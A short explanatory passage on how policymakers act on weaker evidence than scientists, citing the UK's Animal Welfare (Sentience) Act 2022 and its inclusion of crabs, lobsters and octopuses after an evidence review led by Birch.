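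Policymakers sometimes act on weaker evidence than a strict scientist would need to call a question settled. The United Kingdom's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers crabs, lobsters and octopuses as well as vertebrates. The government added these invertebrates after a review of the evidence led by Birch, although some scientists still doubt that crabs feel anything.
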